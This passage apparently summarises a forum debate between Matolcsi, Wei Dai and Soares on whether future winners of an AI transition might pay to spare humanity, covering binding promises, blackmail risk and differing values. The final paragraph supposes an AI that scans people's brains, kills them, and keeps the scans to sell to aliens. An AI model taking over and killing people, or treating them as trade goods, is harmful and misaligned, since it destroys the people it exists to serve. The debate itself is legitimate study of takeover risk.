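Matolcsi originally promised to help pay for the powerless to be spared. Wei Dai objected that nobody today can bind their future self, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only one hundred-millionth of their money. Wei Dai thought even that might seem like a lot to people who could always use more resources to create what they valued. Matolcsi later agreed that nobody should promise specific actions yet, partly because such promises might invite blackmail.

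Whether the trade seems worthwhile depends on what the winners value. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would rather fill 10 planets with people than give them up to save one. Matolcsi would still make the trade, out of an ordinary wish for friends and their children to survive. The winners would already be safe, so they would have to care about people they could never meet to make the trade.

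Soares thinks a simpler rescue is more plausible. The AI might scan people's brains before killing them and store the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. This would be an ordinary trade, so the AI wouldn't need to predict the behavior of anyone in another universe. But the aliens would have to care enough about humans to spend resources on them that they could use for something else, and would then have to treat them well.
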